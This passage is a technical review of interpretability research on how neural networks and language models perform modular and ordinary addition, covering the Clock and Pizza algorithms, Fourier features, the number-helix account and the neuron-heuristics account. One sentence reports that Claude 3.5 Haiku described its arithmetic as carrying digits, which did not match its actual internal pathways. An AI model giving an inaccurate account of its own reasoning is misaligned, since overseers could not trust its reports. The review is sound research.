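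However, the factor seemed almost absent when Yip and colleagues fitted the logits of their main network. A formula that includes it explained 86% of the variance, while the plain cosines of w(a+b−c) explained 98%. The integral alone could not account for this result.

Each frequency needs many neurons because of small waves that the single-frequency description ignores. In most neurons, the second-largest wave in the input has twice the main frequency. For example, a neuron of frequency 12 also has a small wave of frequency 24. A neuron of frequency 22 has a small wave of frequency 15, because doubling 22 gives 44, and on whole numbers a cosine of frequency 44 has the same values as one of frequency 59 − 44 = 15. The phase of this second wave is about 2φ + π.

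To see what the second wave does, split ReLU(x) into |x|/2 and x/2. The main wave gets its doubled angle from the |x|/2 half. The x/2 half passes each wave through unchanged, so the main wave goes through one cycle as φ makes a full turn and cancels against the output weight, which goes through two. The second wave already goes through two cycles, so it survives and adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

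This term also has the form needed to score the answers, and it helps most when the main term is weakest. When cos(w(a−b)/2) is 0, −cos(w(a−b)) is 1. If the second term is a quarter as strong as the main one, their combined strength ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 depending on the pair, while the main term alone ranges from 0 to 1.

The fits support this account. When Yip and colleagues kept only the |x|/2 half, the formula with the factor explained 99% of the variance and the plain cosines only 85%, so the ranking reversed. Across their other networks, about 84% of neurons had a second wave at twice the main frequency. An analyst who kept only each neuron's largest wave would therefore get the main mechanism right but wrongly predict how the logits depend on a−b.

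He and colleagues show what the factor does when no second wave corrects it. To get an exact formula, they replaced ReLU with squaring, which turns the factor into cos²(w(a−b)/2). A single neuron's contribution to the logit of c is then that factor multiplied by

cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2·cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)

Only the first term does not depend on φ, and the other two cancel when the phases are balanced. Summing over all frequencies leaves a peak at a+b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the network gives its highest score to 11 and smaller boosts to 6 and 16. The correct answer always scores highest, and larger weights can widen the gap by any amount.

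### How training spreads the phases

The task does not determine which frequency or phase a particular neuron takes. He et al. explain the arrangement by tracking the weights through training from small random values, again with squaring in place of ReLU. While all the weights are small, the network gives every answer almost the same probability, and each neuron's weights change in a way that depends almost entirely on their own values.

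At the start, each neuron contains a random mixture of all frequencies. Each frequency has a magnitude α in the input weights, a magnitude β in the output weights and a misalignment δ, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Gradient descent changes them approximately as follows:

dα/dt = 2p·αβ·cos δ

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos δ

dδ/dt = −p·(4β + α²/β)·sin δ

The third equation pushes δ towards zero, so the output phase becomes twice the input phase. The first two make a well-aligned frequency grow, and growth speeds up as the magnitudes increase. A frequency that starts slightly larger or better aligned therefore gains a growing lead over the others in the same neuron. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights largely determine which frequency a neuron ends up with.

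Different neurons start from different random weights, so they settle on different frequencies. The equations also treat all positions on the circle alike, so training aligns the input and output phases with each other without pulling them towards a particular value. Phases that start out uniformly random therefore stay that way, which fits the uneven gaps that Yip and colleagues measured. This may also explain the size of the groups, since every neuron in the layer ends up with some frequency, whether or not it is needed for the sum.

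*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same patterns for a generalised form of modular addition. Its network has separate input weights for the two numbers, and a neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. When the weights are shared, the two input phases are equal, so the output phase is twice the input phase.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) limits the theory by proving that a lone ReLU neuron doesn't have to settle on one frequency. In the main construction, the neuron starts active on exactly one of the p² input pairs, and training switches it off completely. Its weights then stop changing, with their energy spread equally over all frequencies. In another version, the neuron stays active and memorises a single entry of the addition table.

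These starting points have a positive probability, which is enough to refute a claim about all neurons, but they matter little for wide networks with a large modulus. With random Gaussian weights and p = 59, the chance that a neuron starts out active on exactly one pair is below one in a trillion. The counterexample is therefore compatible with the regularity that He and colleagues observed in a layer of 512 neurons.

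A bigger gap is that the account of early training does not explain the doubled waves. When He and colleagues trained ReLU networks from single-frequency starting weights, small extra waves appeared in the input weights at three and five times the main frequency, whereas Yip and colleagues found extra waves at twice the main frequency. The account therefore also leaves the correction for awkward pairs unexplained. That correction may develop later in training, once the neurons' errors begin to affect one another.

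### Where a search for a sparse basis would stop

In a network like that of He and colleagues, the Fourier description of each neuron needs a frequency, two phases and two magnitudes. The whole layer of 512 neurons therefore needs 512 frequencies and 2,048 other numbers. A method that looks for the basis with the fewest terms per neuron would stop there, because one wave on each side of the ReLU is the minimum. Its output would still be a list of 512 rules, each always favouring the same answers.

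Treating the neurons as sample points of one integral shortens the list further. Their individual phases then don't matter, as long as together they cover the circle well enough. An approximate description of the layer needs only the frequencies, their strengths and the rule that output phases are double the input phases. It is less exact than the longer list because it leaves out the uneven spacing and the second waves.

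The choice of coordinates made that idea easier to find, although no change of basis produces it. Yip and colleagues wrote each wave as a magnitude and a phase instead of as sine and cosine coefficients. This makes the link between a neuron's input and output weights a straight line on a plot, whereas with sine and cosine coefficients the link involves squares and products, which are much harder to spot. A method that examined only the neurons' activity would miss the link, because half of it is in the output weights. Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labour-intensive and say it would need automated tools to be practical for other networks.

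## Different algorithms read from the same frequencies

Two networks can use the same sines and cosines and still add numbers differently. Attention does some of the multiplying in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but none in the networks that Yip and colleagues studied. Since 2023, researchers who agree that such networks use sines and cosines have disagreed about whether the networks run one algorithm or two.

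### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and described two procedures. Both start by placing each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is again 2πk/p.

"The Clock and the Pizza" uses the name Clock for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found. Clock multiplies the coordinates of the points for a and b, as the angle-addition identities require, to get the point on the circle at angle w(a+b). The score for answer c is cos(w(a+b−c)).

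Pizza averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle:

cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 7 and 9, which also add up to 4 modulo 12, lies towards 8 o'clock, directly opposite. The network therefore has to identify the line regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint is on. The lines for different answers cut the disc into thin slices, hence the name.

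To ignore the side, a network needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues give a small version based on the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. This approximation is off by at most about 0.17 and turns the half angle into the full one. Trained networks use more neurons and come closer to the integral that Yip and colleagues worked out. The resulting score is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), which is Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

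That factor is Pizza's weakness. On a clock face, 12 and 6 add up to 6, and 1 and 7 add up to 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint is the same for two different sums. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some are nearly so.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with constant attention, Model A, with one that learns its attention, Model B.

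| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to small changes in a's embedding and in b's embedding. In Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is, so the responses generally differ. In Pizza, only the sum of the two points matters, so the responses are the same. Model A's constant attention passes on little besides that sum, which makes high gradient symmetry almost inevitable. The measurement therefore rules out Clock in Model A but doesn't establish that the model uses Pizza.

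Distance irrelevance measures how much the logits of the correct answers vary among pairs with the same difference a−b, relative to their variation over all pairs. Pizza should score low because the difference determines its extra factor. Zhong and colleagues treat this metric as the decisive test for Pizza.

They also replaced Model A's embedding with a version that keeps only one circle, and fitted both formulas to all the logits. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

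Zhong and colleagues blended constant and learned attention in different proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. One-layer networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. They suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

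### What a good fit can hide

Clock's 75% is not far below the 81% it scored on artificial Pizza logits in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, where Pizza scored the same on artificial Clock logits. The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| has an average of 2/π and a mean square of 1/2, so replacing it with a constant captures (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 = 8/π², or 81%, of the variance. An analyst who fitted only the Clock formula and got 80% could not tell whether the network was running Pizza or an imprecise version of Clock. Zhong and colleagues have better evidence because they fitted both formulas to the same logits and one formula reached 99%.

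A sharper test measures how much the Pizza terms add to a fit that already includes the Clock terms. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, they add 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits and at most 0.0012 for the trained networks, about as much as for noise. Those networks also had distance irrelevance above 0.97, so they did not run Pizza. The Clock formula explained only 0.57 of the logit variance in the reference network, which adds modulo 31, but the fitted formula still classified every held-out pair correctly when it replaced the network. Since the wrong algorithm can reach a fit of 0.81, the quality of fit does not by itself identify the algorithm.

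The result also depends on what the analyst removes before fitting. Yip and colleagues fitted the complete logits of their constant-attention network and got the opposite ranking, with the plain cosines fitting better than the formula that includes the factor. Circle isolation probably explains part of the difference. Each of Model A's three main circles has a partner at twice its frequency, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. The partner contributes the same correction that Yip and colleagues traced to their neurons' second waves, so isolating a main circle removes that correction. The partners matter little in Model A, where they reach only 16.7% accuracy on their own, but in Yip and colleagues' network the correction was strong enough to hide the factor.

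### One template for both

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, remainders for moduli without common factors determine a number. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. In the approximate version, each frequency picks out a run of numbers that are neighbours on its circle, and the answer lies where the runs for several frequencies overlap.

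McCracken and colleagues tested whether the inputs to first-layer neurons follow one wave in a plus one wave in b. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, depth and architecture, with ten random starts per setting, and replaced the neurons with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a large part of the range. Nanda and colleagues' fits included products of an a wave and a b wave. The two descriptions can both be correct, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the ReLU's outputs, and clipping a sum of two waves creates such products.

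The theorem that first-layer neurons activate on approximate cosets follows almost directly from the wave shape, so it adds little evidence. The template also suggests that when the modulus is composite, and exact cosets therefore exist, networks should favour frequencies that match them. This prediction could more easily have failed, but it held for all the architectures across 5,000 networks that add modulo 66.

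None of this conflicts with Zhong and colleagues, because McCracken and colleagues explicitly allow for "very different pizza or clock circuits" beneath their template.

Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. The others formed a third group, whose embeddings showed lines or looping curves, which suggested further algorithms. McCracken and colleagues attribute these shapes to principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the data vary most. If the first direction carries one frequency and the second another, plotting them against each other gives a looping curve, although each frequency has its own circle. The supposed extra algorithms would then be an artifact of the chosen directions. This explanation may be incomplete, because the circularity score of Zhong and colleagues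 checks each direction separately, and pure waves of different frequencies would pass. Something else must explain why networks fail the score, such as directions that blend several frequencies.

### One representation for both

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock circuit does not occur naturally. They took all the neurons of one frequency and treated their inputs as a cloud of 3,481 points, one for each pair of numbers. The cloud would be a circle if attention had already added the angles of the two numbers, and a filled disc if it had only added their points.

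They applied this to Model A and Model B, using the files that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both clouds were discs, and two directions explained over 99% of the variance in each. In a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side, four directions each explained about 25% of the variance, and the cloud was a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers then counted connected pieces and holes in the clouds of 100 networks for each design and depth. The first-layer clouds of both kinds of transformer were mostly discs.

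A further comparison, covering 703 networks of each design, measured how far apart the designs are in the input pairs that activate their neurons most. The distance was 0.02 to 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either of them and the side-by-side network. This comparison assumes that each neuron receives one wave in a and one in b, so it cannot test whether attention multiplies. Neither can the theorem that such neurons produce only discs or tori, which makes the same assumption. The clouds from Model B are better evidence because they do not depend on that assumption.

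The side-by-side networks also show why distance irrelevance is a weaker test for Clock than it seemed. They score high on it, although they have no attention to multiply anything. Each neuron can have separate phases for a and b, so its input becomes

2 · cos( (w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2 ) · cos( (w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂)/2 )

The pairs that a neuron handles badly now depend on φ₁ − φ₂. If this difference varies enough across neurons, the weaknesses average out and the logits hardly depend on a−b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the older measurements mainly detect whether the two phases are equal.

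The two papers conflict about Model B, because Zhong and colleagues say that its attention produces the sum of the angles, and the disc contradicts this for the frequency examined. But the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetry over all combinations of a, b and c instead of a random 100, the results for the two kinds of transformer overlapped but were still 0.78 apart, which they label a very strong difference. They also found that, with learned attention, some neurons receive an additional term that depends on a+b, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity.

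In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make the more moderate claim that both architectures contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. They see the networks as differing in how much multiplication their attention contributes, which fits the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues suspected near the boundary between the two algorithms. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed a definition of "algorithm" one uses.

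### Frequencies as voters

The question of whether a network runs one algorithm or many heuristics also applies to its frequencies. Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with only one circle left and 91.4% with three, although a footnote in the same paper gives 99.7% for three. Adding the three partners raised accuracy to 100%. Zhong and colleagues describe this as error correction by an ensemble.

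The three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The Pizza factor gives the strength of each circle for a given difference between the inputs:

| Difference a−b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Each circle nearly fails at a different distance, where at least one other circle still works. A Clock network doesn't have these near-failures, but it also benefits from having several frequencies. For p = 113, an ideal cosine gives the right answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers cos(2π/113), a difference of only 0.0015. This difference is the same for every frequency, because changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers score highest.

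A single ideal cosine would still give the right answer the highest score for every pair. But by direct calculation, raising that answer's probability to 99% would mean multiplying the cosine by about 3,400. With the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' network at equal strength, a factor of 4 is enough. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favors using several frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found networks that use just one, but only rarely and with extreme training settings.

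They also estimated how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal strength, the right answer beats every rival by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. With ρ = 0.5 and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n, which is 4.7 for n = 113. The derivation uses approximations, and McCracken and colleagues call it a heuristic at one point, but the number of frequencies in their trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The rule does not cover one-layer networks with one-hot inputs, such as those of He and colleagues, which use every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number so sharply.

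*Grokking Can Be Steered* shows how accuracy builds up as frequencies accumulate. For the reference network, which has 15 frequencies available, keeping only the strongest ones in the input weights had these effects:

| Frequencies kept | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Removing the two strongest frequencies left an accuracy of 0.83. One would expect this gradual change if each frequency contributed separately to the answer. A procedure whose steps all depend on one another would break if it lost any of them.

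The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is therefore imperfect. A remainder modulo 7 leaves 13 candidates among the numbers below 91, and measuring it more precisely doesn't eliminate any of them. With a prime modulus, a single frequency is enough in principle to identify the answer, but it separates some answers only slightly. Adding frequencies makes the answers easier to tell apart, but it isn't needed to rule out candidates the way a second remainder is.

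In practice, each frequency still acts as a heuristic. But these heuristics share one formula and differ only in frequency and strength, and the formula predicts which pairs each heuristic will get wrong. For p = 113, specifying five of the 56 frequencies takes about 22 bits. Together, the heuristics are therefore also a compact algorithm, like the 21-unit layer for p = 7.

### Permutation groups

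A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine permutations. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying one after another gives a third. Unlike in addition, the order matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* explains these networks through group representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices matches combining permutations. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them in its ReLU layer, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of that product times the inverse of c's matrix. The trace is largest for the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), so Clock's formula is a special case.

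The main network relied on two representations. The *sign* representation records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the *standard* representation uses 4-by-4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%.

According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. One such coset is the set of all rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3. McCracken and colleagues take this finding as a refutation of the matrix account, and conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets. They have not tested groups between the extremes of modular addition and permutations.

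"Refutation" overstates the difference between the two readings. A rearrangement of five objects can be written as a 5-by-5 table, with a 1 where an object's row meets the column of the place it moves to and 0s elsewhere. Each entry therefore records whether the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. This table is the standard representation plus a constant part, in different coordinates. The sign representation likewise separates two cosets, the even and the odd rearrangements. Finding these two representations in the weights therefore doesn't show which reading is right. To decide, an analyst has to establish whether the neurons multiply matrices or detect membership in cosets.

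The final score also fits both descriptions. The trace for the standard representation equals the number of objects that c puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer puts all five objects in the right place, and the closest wrong answers, which have two objects swapped, put three there. The sign representation adds 1 to the score of the right answer and subtracts 1 from the scores of those wrong answers, which widens the gap from two to four.

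## Addition in language models, rule-like neurons or a number helix

Language models are a harder case than the small networks because they pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, rather than being trained mainly to add. Two studies that appeared within four months of each other made opposite headline claims about how they add. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models combine many unrelated rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that the models place numbers on a helix and rotate it, as in the Clock procedure.

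Both groups examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two open models with six to seven billion parameters, and an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 3 family. But Nikankin and colleagues drew their main results from Llama3-8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark drew theirs from GPT-J, whose neurons have a simpler design. GPT-J got only 23% of additions right when Nikankin and colleagues tested it with bare prompts and numbers up to 300. It got 80.5% right when Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added a short instruction. These differences in models and problems may explain some of the disagreement.

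### Rules found in single neurons

Every number in these experiments is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step. Using activation patching, Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers to the position of the equals sign. MLPs (blocks of neurons) in the middle and later layers then write the answer there. In Llama3-8B, a simple classifier could read the answer from the activity at that position starting at layer 16 of 32.

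They then patched neurons one at a time and ranked them by effect. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, and fixing the other neurons in those layers at their averages preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Across 16 layers, that is 3,200 important neurons for each arithmetic operation.

A program compared each of these neurons with each candidate rule in four steps:

1. It recorded the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300.
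2. If the rule promoted particular results, it multiplied each activation by the amount the neuron's output weights add to the correct answer.
3. It counted the prompts that the rule covers, say k of them, and took the k prompts on which the neuron scored highest.
4. It accepted the match if the rule covered at least 60% of those prompts.

The candidate rules came in five types. A neuron could respond to a range of values, to a remainder (for eleven divisors), to a digit pattern such as a 6 in the tens place, to two equal operands, or, for division only, to a small set of results. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule.

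Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the types by eye imposes human abstractions on the model, and they suggest looking for a method that avoids this. They also had no independent record of what any neuron does, so they chose the 60% threshold by estimating false matches by hand. The threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron that ignores parity would score about 50% on "the first number is even", because that rule covers about half of all prompts, while a neuron that ignores the last digit would score only about 10% on "the result ends in 8".

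The ablations are better evidence because they test whether the labels predict anything. Switching off all the neurons of one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues say accuracy did not fall further because several rules support each answer and many neurons fire on only some of the prompts their rule covers.

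In a second test, removing neurons from all the rules that apply to a given prompt did much more damage than removing the same number from rules that don't apply. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training examined. So the labels do help predict which neurons matter for which problem.

They are less useful for predicting mistakes. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

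### A helix with four periods

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how a model represents a single number. They extended *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as showing that a fine-tuned GPT-2 relies on Fourier components of its number representations.

A wave's period is the number of steps it takes to repeat, so a wave of period 10 has the same value at 8, 18 and 28. Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activity for the numbers 0 to 360 and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They added period 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. They then modelled the activity h(a) for a number a as

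h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a matrix of fitted weights. The first term is a straight line and each cosine-sine pair is a circle, which together make a generalised helix. The formula has nine terms, although one of them, sin(2πa/2), is zero for every whole number.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activity at that number with the helix's approximation of the activity for the right number, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they instead patched in the actual activity for the right number, or its approximation by a nine-term polynomial or by the first nine directions from principal component analysis (PCA). The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

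| Task | Actual activity | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the actual activity, compared with 73% for PCA. Two checks suggest that this result isn't due to overfitting. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. But the helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, so the model's number representations probably contain something else that those tasks use.

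A helix for the sum a+b described the activity at the equals sign well, and at some layers its nine terms had a larger effect than 27 PCA directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a+b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

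They also found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in total, were enough for it to solve 80% of the problems. They fitted the input to each of these neurons with straight lines and waves in a, b and a+b, and using the fitted inputs in place of the real ones kept about 75% of the performance. Each fit has 27 parameters, so there are about 124,000 in total. This is far fewer than the 46 million inputs they replace, but far more than the handful of frequencies and strengths that describe the logits of a small modular-addition network.

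Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities to turn the helices for a and b into one for a+b, but they could not isolate this computation, which is the central step in their account. Without isolating it, a helix for a+b is weak evidence for Clock in particular, because the Pizza procedure also ends with waves in a+b. Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest that the MLPs might instead use the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues found in small networks.

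The sum helix also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, so the helix account is weakest in the model family that provided the main evidence for rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama uses modified algorithms because its neurons are gated, meaning that each one multiplies two weighted sums of its input after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. They note that some Llama neurons in the rule study look unlike any they found in GPT-J.

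### Translating rules into waves

One of the Llama3-8B neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Suppose a second neuron responds when the result ends in 8. Each rule can be written as a wave with a threshold. For a result n, the slow wave cos(2π(n−165)/100) exceeds 0.58 from 150 to 180, and the fast wave cos(2π(n−8)/10) exceeds 0.9 only when n ends in 8.

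| Result n | 148 | 158 | 165 | 168 | 178 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Fast wave | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Passes both thresholds | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

The slow wave repeats every 100 numbers, so it also passes 50 to 80 and 250 to 280. The straight-line part of the helix can rule out those ranges by limiting n to between 100 and 200. That leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule, such as "between 140 and 160", would leave only 158.

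Without thresholds, the waves rank the possible answers. If waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all peak at 158 with equal strength, then 158 scores 4, 148 and 168 score 3.81, and 157 and 159 score 1.12. The most likely mistake is therefore to be off by exactly ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. They tested whether failed carries explain the answers that were ten too low, but those errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

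These errors fit the helix, but they also fit a bag of heuristics, which would tend to give answers that are off by ten if its last-digit rules were reliable and its range rules were imprecise.

Rewriting the rules as waves proves little by itself, because any function on a finite set of numbers can be written as a sum of waves. It also doesn't make an individual rule shorter, since a range needs two endpoints while its wave version needs a period, a centre and a threshold. Waves give a shorter description only if thousands of rules share a few periods and a common formula determines most of the remaining details.

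Some of the rules don't fit the four periods. Nikankin and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to particular remainders, including remainders on division by 3, 7, 11 and 13. They dropped several other divisors because no neuron matched them, which implies that some neurons did match these four. They also found a subtraction neuron that responds to results that are multiples of 8 and most strongly promotes 192, 384, 288 and 576. Waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 have the same values at 96 and 196, but only 96 is a multiple of 8. The straight-line term could in principle separate these two numbers, but no simple threshold on it would separate all multiples of 8 from other numbers.

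The matching procedure can't distinguish neurons that follow a rule from neurons that respond in a smooth wave. For example, if a neuron's activation and effect on the logits both follow 1 + cos(2π(n−8)/10), its highest-scoring prompts are exactly those with results ending in 8. It matches that rule with a perfect score, even though its activation rises and falls smoothly, because Step 3 keeps only the order of the prompts and discards the shape of the response. The 91% match rate is therefore compatible with a layer in which every neuron responds in a wave.

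The two studies also measured neurons at different points. The rules describe each neuron's output, after the nonlinear function, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted its input. The nonlinear function can turn a smooth wave into something close to an on-off rule, so both descriptions can be right about the same neuron.

Nikankin and colleagues had considered the Fourier account before the helix study appeared. They noted that Zhou and colleagues had studied addition in models fine-tuned on arithmetic, and argued that Fourier features are "only a partial view" of the mechanism. They held that many other features also contribute across the four operations, as do heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. The helix study weakens the point about fine-tuning, because it used models without arithmetic fine-tuning. Its results on division and multiplication support the broader objection. But if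 some heuristics rely on Fourier features, as Nikankin and colleagues allow, then the Fourier features and the heuristics are partly two stages of one computation.

### Digits and learned features

Two other groups described addition without using neuron rules or waves. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that models work out the units, tens and hundreds digits in parallel, with a separate group of neurons for each. To find the group for a digit position, they measured how well each neuron's activity separates problems by the pair of digits in that position.

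They then copied one group's activity from one problem into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so copying only the units group's activity from the second problem into the first should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These are the best results from several cutoffs for group membership, so they are somewhat optimistic.

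The groups are also large. In Llama 3 8B they include about 60% of each layer's neurons, while the rule study needed only 1.5%. Many of the neurons in these groups may therefore reflect a digit without doing much to produce it.

Carries seem to depend on other parts of the network. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231, the model's answer mostly moved towards 572. It would have moved towards 582 if the units group had also carried a 1 into the tens.

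Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of these digit circuits. In a small check by eye of the highest-scoring neurons, they found one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999 and one in the units group that responds to even results. The idea also fits the wave account, because a number's last digit gives its position on the circle of period 10 and its last two digits give its position on the circle of period 100.

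In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku with an auxiliary network that breaks the model's activity into features, which are directions learned from that activity. They plotted when each feature is active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel pathways. An approximate pathway leads from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. An exact one leads from a 6 and a 9 in the units place to a feature for sums that end in 5. If "near 92" means within five, only 95 fits both. Combining the pathways this way resembles combining the slow and fast waves in the subtraction example, but the researchers describe the exact pathway as a memorised lookup table and call both pathways heuristics. When they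 asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match either pathway.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in astronomical tables, spreadsheets and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume dates from 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread article shows that the feature affects predictions even in prompts that don't look like sums.

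A table of this kind is hard to place on either side of the debate because it would be both a heuristic ensemble and part of a compact algorithm. Ignoring order, there are 55 pairs of digits, so 55 such features would cover every case. Each would be a memorised rule that determines only the last digit, but one general rule, to output the last digit of the pair's sum, would generate the whole set. The published examples don't establish that the model has all 55 features.

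### The step that makes the sum

A neuron can respond to results ending in 8 only if it combines the last digits of the two numbers itself or receives input in which they are already combined. In the second case, a rule about results doesn't explain how the model adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise left unexplained how the model gets from the helices for a and b to the helix for a+b.

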